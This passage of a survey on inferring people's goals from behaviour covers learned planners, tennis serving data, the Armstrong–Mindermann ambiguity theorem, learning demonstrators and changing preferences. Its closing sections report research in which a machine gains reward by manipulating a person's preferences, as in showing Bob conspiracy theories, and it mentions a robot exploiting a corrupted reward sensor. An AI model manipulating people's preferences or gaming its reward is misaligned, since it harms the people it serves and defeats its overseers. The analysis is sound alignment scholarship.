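Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average. But Shah and his co-authors concluded that this benefit was small compared with the loss from approximating planning with a neural network, because an exact calculation reached 98 percent with an optimal person and the networks reached less than 90. Their full results favor learning more than that conclusion suggests. The exact calculation did better for all six people without noise, including the biased ones, but it did very badly for most of the noisy ones and fell well behind the learned planners on average.

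Accurate predictions don't show that these methods have inferred the right rewards, because the planner can learn to predict behaviour with the wrong ones. This happened when the researchers trained the planner and the rewards together without the near-optimal start. The inferred rewards were almost useless, achieving 3 percent of the maximum, yet for the optimal person this version predicted 72 percent of actions correctly in new mazes, compared with 60 to 64 percent for the versions whose rewards were useful.

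### Inferring beliefs when the goal is known

Rewards and beliefs both shape what people do, so an observer who knows the reward can use behaviour to infer the beliefs. Rawat and Rust give the example of professional tennis, where an observer can reasonably assume that the server wants to win the game.

Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied where elite men aim their serves (to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body). They gave the server a reward of 1 for winning a service game and 0 for losing it. Their data covered ten pairings on hard courts, such as Rafael Nadal serving to Novak Djokovic, with about 1,000 to 2,400 serves each. If a server mixes directions because none is better than another, all three should offer the same chance of winning, but for most pairings the chances differed.

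To find out why, the researchers looked for the single set of probabilities, of faulting and of winning the rally, that best explained both the server's choices and the results. They interpreted these as the server's beliefs and compared them with probabilities estimated without assuming that the server chose well. The inferred beliefs made the three directions seem much closer in quality than they were. Anderson and colleagues conclude that the players choose sensibly given their beliefs, but misjudge their own and their opponents' strengths. The researchers calculate that with accurate beliefs, Nadal would win 91.5 percent of his service games against Djokovic instead of 71 percent, as long as Djokovic didn't adapt.

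The inferred beliefs depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. A model in which servers plan the whole game fitted best for only one pairing. Under this model, Nadal's serves to Roger Federer could be explained only by beliefs so pessimistic that they implied he would win 64 percent of games, when he actually won 79 percent. Models in which servers think only about the current point or the current serve fitted best for seven pairings. For the other two, an unrestricted description of behaviour did better than all three models.

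The claim that servers depart from the theory is also disputed. *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play* (Gauriot, Page and Wooders, 2023) used nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were remarkably close to the theory. Anderson and his co-authors attribute the difference largely to muscle memory, meaning that a serve's chance of success may depend on where the previous serves went. When they left this out, they could reject equal chances of winning the point for only two of the ten pairings, instead of nine. But for most pairings they couldn't detect any effect of earlier serves on results, so muscle memory is weak support for so large a claim. They suggest that receivers may anticipate and cancel the effect.

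Dupuy (2026), in *Process Utility in High-Stakes Competition*, used the same public database and made the opposite assumption. The choice here is how much risk to take. A risky serve wins more points outright but misses more often, and a safe one leads to more rallies. Klaassen and Magnus had found in 2009 that players don't strike the best balance, and treated the shortfall as a small inefficiency. Dupuy instead assumes that players optimise perfectly but care about how they win, so that each maximises

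chance of winning the point + w × chance of winning it in a rally.

The weight w was positive for 119 of 151 players, significantly so for 76 of them, and significantly negative for only three. Dupuy estimates that without this taste for rallies, players' share of points won on serve would rise by 0.4 percentage points, which would raise their chance of winning a match by 2.4 percentage points and their expected prize money at the 2025 US Open by about $33,000.

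Unlike the simulations, this evidence comes from real players with a great deal at stake, but their serves alone don't show whether they are cautious by mistake or by preference. Dupuy therefore uses other evidence, including players' statements that they want to enjoy themselves and the fact that top players spend about 90 percent of their practice on rallies. The practice figure could equally come from a mistaken belief that rallies decide more matches than serves do. Telling players the true odds, like the notice at the fork, would be a better test, because it should change the serves of players who were mistaken but not of those who love rallies.

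### How wrong a model can be

Every behavioural model is somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors are harmless. Skalse and Abate set the question up as follows. A true reward function R* produces behaviour through the person's real way of choosing, g. The observer assumes a different way of choosing, f, and finds a reward function R′ for which

f(R′) = g(R*).

The assumed model is robust to the difference between f and g if it can account for any behaviour that g can produce and if, for every R*, any R′ that the observer could find in this way is equivalent to R*. Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R′ and R* to have the same optimal policies, and the stricter one requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

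| Model the observer assumes | Errors that leave the optimal policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | A wrong β only |
| Maximal causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong weight on entropy only |

The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard as long as the best action in each state is also the most common, no matter how often people slip or whether serious slips are rarer than minor ones. The forgetful person breaks this condition on Mondays, when they most often walk to a locked door.

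An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality can also misjudge people who follow the causal-entropy model. Suppose the library path leads to two reading rooms, each with a net value of 1, and the café has a net value of 1.2. The café is the best choice, but having two good rooms raises the soft value of the library path to 1.69, so the person takes it 62 percent of the time. The observer concludes that the person values the best room more than the café.

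A wrong β is harmless if the observer infers all the rewards, because it then only rescales them. It can cause errors if the observer fixes some rewards in advance. If the observer sets the effort of each step at −1 and assumes β = 2 when the person has β = 1, the observer concludes that the library is worth 1.5 more than the café, when the true difference is 2. If the library were moved to three steps away, the person would be indifferent between the two walks, but the observer would expect them to prefer the café.

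Errors about γ or the transition probabilities are far more dangerous. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three standard models is robust to any error in the transition probabilities, however small, or to any error in γ if actions affect what happens next. A given bonus for entering the café and penalty for leaving it cancel at only one value of γ. If the person doesn't discount (γ = 1) but the observer assumes γ = 0.99, a bonus of 500 and a penalty of 505 one step later fit the observed actions. At the person's real γ, however, they lower the value of every café visit by 5. Larger bonuses and penalties would lower it further, so a 1 percent error in γ can produce an error of any size in the reward.

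These are worst cases, because a model fails under the theorem if any reward function that fits the behavior would mislead the observer, including one with a bonus of 500 for opening a door. An observer who makes the same mistake about γ but rules out such bonuses, and knows that the café is worth 1, would value the library at 3.02 instead of 3. This probably helps explain why rough models of bias worked well for Chan and his co-authors, whose observer chose among 64 reward functions, none of them extreme.

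The conclusion also depends on how one measures error in the reward. In an earlier study of the same question, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan used the straight-line distance between two lists of rewards. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be close by this measure yet very different. If two places are equally far away, a reward function that gives 0.01 to the first and 0 to the second is very close to one with the numbers swapped, but the two favour different destinations. They also object that the earlier analysis assumes that a single reward function fits the behaviour best, which is rarely true.

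## Why observation cannot separate goals from planning ability

The notice at the fork can distinguish a forgetful reader from someone who loves the library path only if people who want books act on what they read. A reader who ignores notices would still walk to the locked door as often as someone who loves the path. The observer could also test whether the person ignores notices, but would then have to assume something about how the person responds to that test.

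Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that even a complete record of people's behaviour can't reveal what they want unless the observer assumes something about how they turn their goals into actions.

### Every reward function fits every policy

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the environment and the person's entire policy π. This is more than any real record could provide, and further observation would add nothing. The observer must then split the policy into a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns R into actions and contains every bias, oversight and slip. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

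For any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. One such planner simply returns π whatever reward function it receives. Observed behaviour therefore can't count against any reward function. Every pair of planner and reward function that produces π predicts the behaviour perfectly, so only the observer's prior can favour one pair over another.

When the behavioural model is known, an observer can often reduce ambiguity about a person's goals by watching them in more environments. This does not work if the planner can respond to each new environment in any way at all, because some planner will fit what the person does there whatever goals the observer assumes.

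The person's choices at the fork are consistent even with completely reversed tastes. Under hypothesis L with β = 1, the person goes to the library 73 percent of the time. They would do the same if the library were worth −3 to them and the café −1, each step gained them 1, and β were −1, so that they favoured worse actions. The library walk would then have a Q-value of 2 − 3 = −1 and the café walk 1 − 1 = 0. Reversing the sign of both β and the rewards leaves every product βQ unchanged, so the probability of going to the library is still 0.73 and the two accounts cannot be distinguished from the person's choices. But a machine that acted on the reversed account would take the person to the café every day. Researchers avoid this by assuming that β is positive, which cannot be inferred from people's choices alone.

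Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three "degenerate" pairs that an observer can build from any person's policy alone. For someone who always goes to the library, the pairs are:

| Planner | Reward function | What the person supposedly wants | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing | Anything |
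| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | To do what they already do | Copy the person |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | To do anything else | Avoid whatever the person does |

Under the indifferent and greedy pairs, the person never makes a mistake. Under the anti-greedy pair, everything they do is a mistake.

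Restricting the planner to a few plausible types may not remove the ambiguity. Heidhues and Strack (2021), in *Identifying Present Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who repeatedly decides whether to complete a task before a deadline. The net benefit of completing it varies randomly from day to day, and the person may give extra weight to whatever happens immediately. They prove that the chance of completing the task, if it is still undone, rises towards the deadline, and that any record with this pattern fits any strength of bias, given a suitable distribution of benefits, as long as the person foresees their own bias either fully or not at all. For example, if a student finishes an essay on the last night, the timing doesn't show whether they were procrastinating or had better things to do on every earlier day.

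### How large a mistake remains possible

Armstrong and Mindermann take their estimate of the possible damage from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines that receive false reward signals. In one example, a household robot gets the maximum reading when it stands in the shower, because the water short-circuits its reward sensor. If any fault is possible, the robot can't tell whether standing in the shower is really good or whether it should be baking cakes. The proof relies on reversing the reward.

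1. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the machine's policy earns a total of G over t steps under the reward function R. Under the reversed reward function 1 − R, it earns t − G.
2. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn under R. The machine's regret under R is M − G.
3. Under 1 − R, the best possible total is t − m, so the machine's regret is (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m.
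4. The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst possible policy under R. At least one of them must be half of that or more.

A person's behaviour can't rule out either R or 1 − R, so the result also applies to a machine that learns by watching people. Suppose the machine at the fork considers only L and its reversal. Taking the person to the library loses 0 under L and 1 under the reversal, while taking them to the café loses 1 under L and 0 under the reversal. Choosing by coin toss loses 0.5 on average under either, and no policy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

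Armstrong and Mindermann call the potential regret "near-maximal", but this theorem guarantees only half the maximum. It also concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that a large loss is likely. Everitt and colleagues find their own result unsurprising and treat it as a reason to add assumptions, for example that designers have made sure the reward signal is correct in certain states.

### A preference for simple explanations

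When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that this preference does not rule out a planner that does not use its own reward function, even though such a planner looks contrived.

The complexity of a pair here is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair.

1. Any compatible pair yields the policy in one short step, by applying p to R. No compatible pair can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy.
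2. The policy yields each degenerate pair in a few short steps. The greedy pair, for example, needs only the policy, an instruction to return 1 when an action matches it, and a search for the largest value.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as short as any compatible pair can be.
4. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes only a short instruction. So the person's true reward function and its exact opposite belong to pairs of about the same length.

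Armstrong and Mindermann prove these claims for any programming language in which the operations involved add at most c bits, for some small c. The claims depend mainly on this condition, and they argue informally but plausibly that ordinary languages meet it. A search for the largest value, for instance, is a simple loop. But someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair is extremely long. Switching between two languages changes all lengths by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large, and researchers have no agreed definition of a reasonable language.

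Being "about as short" also leaves room for a real preference. In the usual version of a simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of ten bits changes the odds by a factor of about a thousand. If the sensible pair were the shortest of all, simplicity might still favour it strongly. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a further claim, that sensible pairs are clearly longer than degenerate ones. They offer this as a conjecture, with three qualitative arguments:

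- A sensible pair has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.
- Knowing the behaviour doesn't settle which parts of it are mistakes. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways in one study, and in another, people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument.
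- People have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to get from behaviour to preferences.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, and limiting the complexity of the planner alone favours the greedy pair. Requiring both parts to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still meet the requirement by combining two of them, using one in half the states and the other in the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann also consider counting running time. The greedy pair then looks wasteful, because it runs the whole policy once for every action it compares. They sketch a proof that the greedy pair can run almost as fast as the policy, but only if the planner has access to the reward function's program code.

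### Whether the argument proves too much

The same reasoning seems to apply to physics. The history of the universe corresponds to the policy, the laws of nature to the planner, and the initial conditions to the reward function. A degenerate theory has empty initial conditions and a single law that specifies the entire history. This theory is about as short as the best theory, because it can use the best theory to generate the history. If short degenerate alternatives made simplicity useless, physicists couldn't rely on simplicity either.

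This objection weakens the case for the conjecture. A sensible pair may be very complicated and still be the shortest way to generate complicated behaviour. It can also contain more information than the behaviour without being longer. For example, the shortest program that prints the first million square numbers contains the rule for squaring, which also gives squares that are not in the list. If people pursue what they want by imperfect planning, the shortest program for their behaviour may contain the sensible planner and reward function. Each degenerate pair would then be that program with a little added.

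One answer to the objection is that physicists can often check a theory by creating new conditions, while an observer who knows a person's whole policy already knows what they would do in every situation. All the compatible pairs imply the same actions and differ only in which actions were mistakes. Another answer is that a sensible pair also has to give the size of the mistake in every situation. If a simple rule could extract this from behaviour, it would add almost nothing to the program's length. Nobody has found such a rule, which is some evidence for the conjecture, but only weak evidence, since physicists haven't found a complete theory of nature either.

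The objection is weakest when distinguishing a person's true reward function from its negative. Each reward function is paired with a planner, and the two pairs differ by two minus signs, one on the planner and one on the reward function. Which pair is shorter depends on the language used to describe them. A language whose basic operation finds the smallest value instead of the largest would favour the reversed pair.

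Even if the conjecture is false, the shortest program for a person's behaviour may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. It could have many interacting parts, and someone would still have to decide which of them a machine should serve and which it should correct.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

People often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. Such an assumption favours one pairing of goals and planning ability over another, even though both predict the same behaviour.

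In *Normative assumptions: regret*, Armstrong treats these assumptions as part of the definition of what a person wants rather than a method of discovering it. A reader points out in a comment that this seems to presuppose that there are no independent moral facts. Someone who believes in such facts could use the same assumptions but would have to accept that they might be false.

In Armstrong's example, a person receives either a sword or an iPhone by chance. If they get the sword, they say they are happy, and if they get the iPhone, they say they are unhappy. They can't influence which gift they receive, so the only behaviour to observe is what they choose to say. If the observer assumes that expressions of regret are accurate, they can conclude that the person prefers the sword. But the person could still be completely irrational. They might want to lie about their preference and be so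 bad at it that they tell the truth.

Suppose the person can also affect which gift they get, and tries to get the sword. The observer could still suppose that the person is rational about gifts and irrational about speech, but it is simpler to suppose that the person is rational about both. A preference for simplicity now helps, because the assumption about regret already determines which gift the person wants.

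Even with this assumption, an observer may still be unable to infer what someone prefers. People thank a beloved relative for a disappointing present, and if someone regrets every choice, their regret doesn't show which one they prefer. Armstrong acknowledges that sincere regret depends on context in complicated ways, so the observer needs a complicated rule to recognise it.

A second essay, *Normative assumptions: answers, emotions, and narratives* (2017), discusses why people call some behaviour a bias. Someone who has just heard a high but irrelevant number will usually offer more for a product than someone who has heard a low one. Armstrong expects that people would also offer more to a seller who compliments them than to one who insults them. He regards the effect of the number as a bias, the effect of an insult broadcast to the world as perfectly rational, and the effect of a private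 insult as something in between. The price changes in all three cases, so the distinction depends on a judgement about what ought to matter to a buyer.

Economists often argue that someone is irrational by showing that their inconsistent choices would let a trader repeatedly take their money. A commenter on the essay points out that this isn't conclusive, because the person might enjoy making those choices and be paying for the pleasure. The choices themselves don't rule out this explanation. Most people would dismiss it because they know what people tend to care about.

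An observer could therefore adopt the judgements most people agree on. People probably agree so often because they use similar mental processes to understand themselves and others. These processes make the judgements feel simple, but a machine without them would need a long program to reproduce the same judgements. The observer would also need a way to handle disagreements between people and cultures, and would repeat any mistake that most people make.

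### Learning from labelled examples

Researchers can train a machine on behaviour for which they already know the reward, instead of writing these judgements down. Shah and colleagues used such examples to learn a planner. In *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues train a neural network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without a planner. On Shah and colleagues' maze tests, the network came close to the maximum reward for all 12 kinds of simulated people.

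Schwarzer and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated robot arm, using 1,280 training tasks. In one test, the network received only gestures in which the arm reached towards a goal, and it inferred rewards for picking up an object and placing it there. A robot trained on these rewards closed 82 percent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 percent for one trained on the true rewards. The network also did well when the arm consistently reached for the wrong place, because the labelled examples showed how that place related to the goal.

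Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this method eventually makes the best possible use of the behaviour. The proof assumes that behaviour in later use comes from the same distribution as in training. The experiments also relied on known rewards, which the researchers had written. Nobody has such labels for what real people want, and they leave open how to extend the method to rewards that have to be estimated.

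Armstrong argues that labelling people's statements as true or misleading is "just asking humans again, at a meta level". The labellers' own biases then become part of the definition of what people want. Researchers could instead use games and laboratory tasks, where the instructions largely fix the goal, but they would have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes elsewhere. Shah and colleagues think even a milder version of this assumption is strong, because people may use different rules of thumb for different tasks.

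### Looking inside the person

The theorem covers only behaviour, so facts about how a person reaches a decision might help choose between explanations that fit the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want money and think, from the odds, that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, from his confident play, that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but each leads her to call when combined with the matching belief about Bob's cards.

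If Alice were a computer program, a scientist could answer the question by reading her code. One version of the program estimates the chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But reading the code works only if the variable named "chance of winning" actually represents the chance of winning. Brains don't have named variables, so the scientist would first have to establish what each pattern of activity represents.

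Armstrong also suggests looking for signs of genuine regret in the brain and body. To find them, a scientist would first need cases of regret that everyone accepts as genuine, and choosing those cases requires a normative assumption too.

### Why unlimited data would not be enough

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015) that the main difficulty isn't a shortage of data. He imagines an observer with unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations, including how they would answer any question. The observer only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants, and Christiano considers even this problem wide open.

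Machine-learning researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. The table here is already perfectly accurate, but a machine that followed it could only imitate the person. To do better, the machine needs a model of which parts of the person's behaviour are mistakes, and improving predictive accuracy doesn't provide one. Christiano therefore calls the model of errors "the main affair". He doubts that describing how people fall short of their goals is any easier than describing all of their behaviour. Asking what the human brain optimises may not help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their goals.

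The problem is smaller in narrow tasks where people act almost rationally and a simple model of their errors is roughly right. Christiano thinks inferring goals with such a model can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company. Those decisions have much wider consequences, and a machine that only matched human experts would repeat their mistakes.

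## People who are still learning, and preferences that change

A person's errors are even harder to model if those errors change from week to week. Rawat and Rust describe stationary problems, in which the rules never change, as the dominant framework in both econometrics and reinforcement learning. Most methods for inferring objectives also assume that the person follows the same policy throughout the record. A newcomer to the town breaks this assumption because they have never been to the café or the library and don't yet know which they prefer.

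Suppose hypothesis L is true, but the newcomer goes to the café on the first three days because it is nearer. An observer who assumes settled tastes and β = 1 raises the probability of C from 0.50 to 0.98. If the newcomer tries the library on the fourth day out of curiosity, the observer also misreads that visit as a sign that the newcomer likes books. These errors are harder to correct for than those from a fixed bias, which distorts choices in the same way each time, because the newcomer's ignorance fades at a rate the observer doesn't know.

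In 1998, Russell asked whether an observer could find the reward function "by observation during, rather than after, learning" (quoted in Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021, *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*). Most later work assumed that the demonstrator had finished learning.

### Two kinds of learner

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, take up Russell's question. In the simplest version, a bandit problem, a person repeatedly chooses from the same k options and sees the reward each time. The observer sees the choices but not the rewards, and has to estimate the true reward function R* after every round. This can't be done without assuming something about how the person learns, so they consider two possible assumptions.

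- A no-regret learner does almost as well in the long run as someone who picked the best option every time. After T rounds, the reward they have lost by comparison is at most f(T), where f(T)/T shrinks to zero. If f(T) = √T, the average loss per round is at most 0.1 after 100 rounds and 0.01 after 10,000.
- A Boltzmann learner applies the Boltzmann formula to their current estimate of the rewards. In each round, take the estimate's largest error for any option. The sum of these errors is at most f(T), which again grows more slowly than T. The person's ignorance of their own tastes fades, but they never stop choosing worse options now and then.

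The observer's own error can be measured in three ways, each summed over the T rounds. The best-response distance is the reward lost by taking the option the observer thinks is best. The KL divergence, an average of log probability ratios, compares the Boltzmann choice probabilities under the observer's estimate with those under R*. The strictest measure is the largest error in the estimated reward of any option. The observer succeeds if the total grows more slowly than T, so that the average error shrinks to zero.

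| Learner | Best-response distance | KL divergence | Largest reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-regret | At most 1 + f(T) | Impossible | Impossible |
| Boltzmann | Conjecture: order β√(kT) | Conjecture: order β√(kT) | Order √(T log T), if f(T) = √T |

### Knowing what is best, but not by how much

An observer can find a no-regret learner's best option by assigning a reward of 1 to the learner's last choice and 0 to everything else. The observer then always picks the learner's previous choice, and so incurs the same losses one round later. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, a bad first guess adds at most 1 to the observer's total loss. In problems with several states, the observer repeats the learner's last action in each state, and this limit becomes the number of states.

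The rewards themselves cannot be inferred from the observed actions. Suppose the newcomer happens to pick the library on the first day and goes there every day afterwards. These choices have zero regret under two very different reward functions, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

| Reward function | Library | Café | Regret from always choosing the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 1 | 0 | 0 |
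| Indifference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

The rewards differ by 0.5, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.25 under one of the two reward functions. This happens every day, so the total error can reach at least T/4 and never averages out. The two reward functions also imply different Boltzmann choices, which rules out success on the KL measure. The difference matters once the person has a reason to go elsewhere. If ice on the library path lowers the value of that walk by 0.2, a machine that takes the person to the café instead leaves them 0.8 worse off under strong preference and 0.2 better off under indifference.

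A Boltzmann learner reveals more because they keep making mistakes. As in the Hotz-Miller method, the observer takes logarithms of the choice frequencies, then divides by β and fixes the sum of the rewards in advance. With probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error at round t is then less than

(2/(βκ)) × √(2 log(2k(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1)) + (1/κ) × f(t − 1)/(t − 1).

Here κ is the smallest probability of any option in either the record so far or the person's eventual behaviour. The proof has three steps.

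1. The frequencies are close to the average of the person's choice probabilities so far, by a standard inequality for sums of random steps. This produces the first term.
2. That average is close to the person's eventual probabilities, because an error of δ in the estimated rewards changes a Boltzmann probability by at most βδ/2. This produces the second term.
3. Taking logarithms turns probabilities back into rewards and magnifies the errors by at most 2/(βκ).

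The guarantee is weak for rarely chosen options. At the fork under L with β = 1, κ is about 0.27. If f(t) = √t and ε = 0.05, the bound after 10,000 choices is still 0.42 for each option, so the observer's estimate of the difference between the two walks could be off by up to 0.85, when the true difference is 1. This is a worst case, and chance variation in the frequencies would typically shift the estimated difference by only about 0.02. But the bound also excludes the rounds before the person has tried every option, which may take a long time if there are many options.

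In the bandit problem, if every estimated reward is within δ of the truth, the option that looks best is at most 2δ worse than the real best, and the KL divergence is at most 2βδ. The proved result therefore already implies that both averages shrink to zero, and the conjectures leave open only whether some method achieves the faster rate, which doesn't depend on κ. Achieving it would also require the person to learn at least that fast, because an observer can't infer tastes that the person hasn't discovered.

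### What the timing of exploration reveals

An observer who knows exactly how someone learns can recover the rewards even if the learner ends up always choosing the best option. Guo and his co-authors show this for a learner who tries every remaining option in turn and drops one when its average falls more than 2√(2 log T / n) below the leader's after n tries of each. Small differences take longer to detect, so the observer can infer how much worse an option is from when the learner drops it. With T = 10,000, an option dropped after about 295 tries is roughly 0.5 worse than the best, and one dropped after about 1,180 tries is roughly 0.25 worse.

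This requires the amount of exploration to depend on the rewards. Someone who decides in advance to choose at random for a month and then commits to the favourite has vanishing average regret, but their choices show only which option did better. Guo and colleagues also prove that, whatever the method, the observer's error can't in general fall faster than one over the square root of the number of times the person tries the worse option. Quick learners seldom try it, so their preferences are hard to infer.

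People usually make up their minds about a café after far fewer than 295 visits, and their exact learning rule is unknown. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also assumes a learner who improves by small gradient steps of a known size. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning* (2023), Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues instead fit the learning rule to data with a neural network, assuming that each action is nearly optimal given the person's current beliefs. In their user study, a robot arm that planned with such a model helped people learn to control the arm.

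Researchers have tested the no-regret assumption on real people in auctions. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, proposed using the assumption to infer how much advertisers value a click. The observer picks the value for which the actual bids would have had the least regret. Nisan and Noti (2016), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, applied this method to 120 participants after assigning them values between 21 and 45 coins. The typical error was 23 percent in auctions where honest bidding is the best strategy, the same as for averaging the bids. In a more common type of auction, it was 26 percent, compared with 29 and 31 percent for two standard methods.

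An observer can infer a reward from low regret here because only one number in the payoff is unknown. But participants with the lowest value had high regret. Even in the second half of the session, they missed out on more than half of what the best fixed bid would have earned them, while those with the highest value missed out on less than 6 percent. The low-value participants kept bidding too much, perhaps because they disliked losing, so the method overestimated their values.

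### Choosing for someone who is still learning

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) asked in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* how a machine could help a person who starts out not knowing what they want, unlike the person in an assistance game. In each round, the person asks for an option, the machine picks that option or another one, and the person receives the reward. The machine sees the requests but never the rewards.

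If the person already knows which option is best for them and only slips at random, the machine can pick whatever they have asked for most often, and its expected total loss stays finite however long they play. If the person is still learning, the same rule can go wrong permanently. Suppose the newcomer's first library visit falls on an unusually noisy day, and they ask for the café from then on. The machine keeps taking them to the café, so they never find out that the library is normally quiet. Chan and colleagues prove that a learner who always asks for the option with the best average so far can get stuck in this way. A better machine occasionally takes the person to every option, though less and less often, and otherwise follows their most frequent request.

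They also trained neural networks to assist simulated people who had 50 rounds to choose among four options, each giving a reward of 1 with an unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The table gives the change in total reward compared with no assistance.

| How the simulated person learns | Machine has the right model | Machine assumes they know their tastes but slip |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best so far, sometimes at random | +2.13 | −3.95 |
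| Repeats an option after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours promising or uncertain options, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Learns almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

Four of the five people did worse with a machine that ignored their learning than with no help. The loss in the last row under the right model comes from imperfect training, since the machine could have avoided it by following every request. A wrong model of learning can also do harm, as in the first row, where the person lost reward under every model except the right one.

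The person who switches after every loss does badly alone because they never settle on one option. With the machine's help, their regret fell to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best unassisted learner. Each request shows the machine whether the last reward was 1 or 0, so the machine can do the learning for them. How well someone learns alone is therefore a poor guide to how much a machine can help them.

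In another version, the machine had to decide in each round whether to act or let the person act. It first tried the options on the person's behalf, then watched their choices, and finally took over. In the fork example, the machine would take the newcomer to both places before inferring anything from their choices. All the learners were simulated, though, and Chan and colleagues leave more realistic models of people to future work.

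### When the machine changes what a person wants

Taking someone to the library may create a liking for it as well as reveal one. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that after making a choice, people often value the chosen option more and the rejected one less, mainly when their preferences were weak or uncertain beforehand. Newcomers' preferences are weak or uncertain in this way. Preferences also change with age, hunger and company.

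Suppose a person prefers the library, but the machine infers that they prefer the café and takes them there every day for a year. They come to like it, so the café is now worth 3 to them and the library 1. When the machine lets them choose, they go to the café. The machine predicted this choice correctly, but its inference a year earlier was wrong. The new choice can't reveal that mistake because the machine changed the preferences it was supposed to measure.

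AI systems can change people's minds. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, cite an experiment in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on policy. In another experiment, short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds changing preferences to the MDP. A variable θ stands for the person's state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The machine's actions can change both θ and the state of the world, and the person judges each step by a reward function R_θ that depends on θ.

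In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and currently values it at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who values each further showing at +100. If the machine adds up Bob's satisfaction as it occurs, the total becomes positive at the third step (−100 + 100 + 100 = 100), so the machine scores well by making Bob easier to satisfy.

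Carroll and his co-authors prove a general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't change back after switching. If the machine can get a higher long-run average reward after the change than before, then changing the person is optimal whenever the machine plans far enough ahead, because the initial loss of reward happens only once while the gain continues.

### Whose judgement should count

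A designer has to decide which of the person's reward functions the machine should serve. Carroll and his co-authors compare eight answers.

| Objective | What the machine aims for | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step, as the person judges it at the time | Changing people pays if it makes them easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Every step, as the person judges it at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
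| Initial reward | Every step, as the person judged it at the start | It can lock in old preferences or make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts | Each step, as the person would have judged it without the machine | It gives up on helping people improve their preferences, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, without altering how preferences would have developed | Often only inaction qualifies |
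| Myopic reward | The immediate step only | Some influence pays at once, and the machine can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Every step, by one reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and the machine may still push the person away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | A policy that every reward function the person could come to have rates at least as highly as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

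Serving a person's initial preferences can still give a machine a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. A machine that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then finds he hates it, but the machine keeps encouraging him because it still counts only what he originally wanted.

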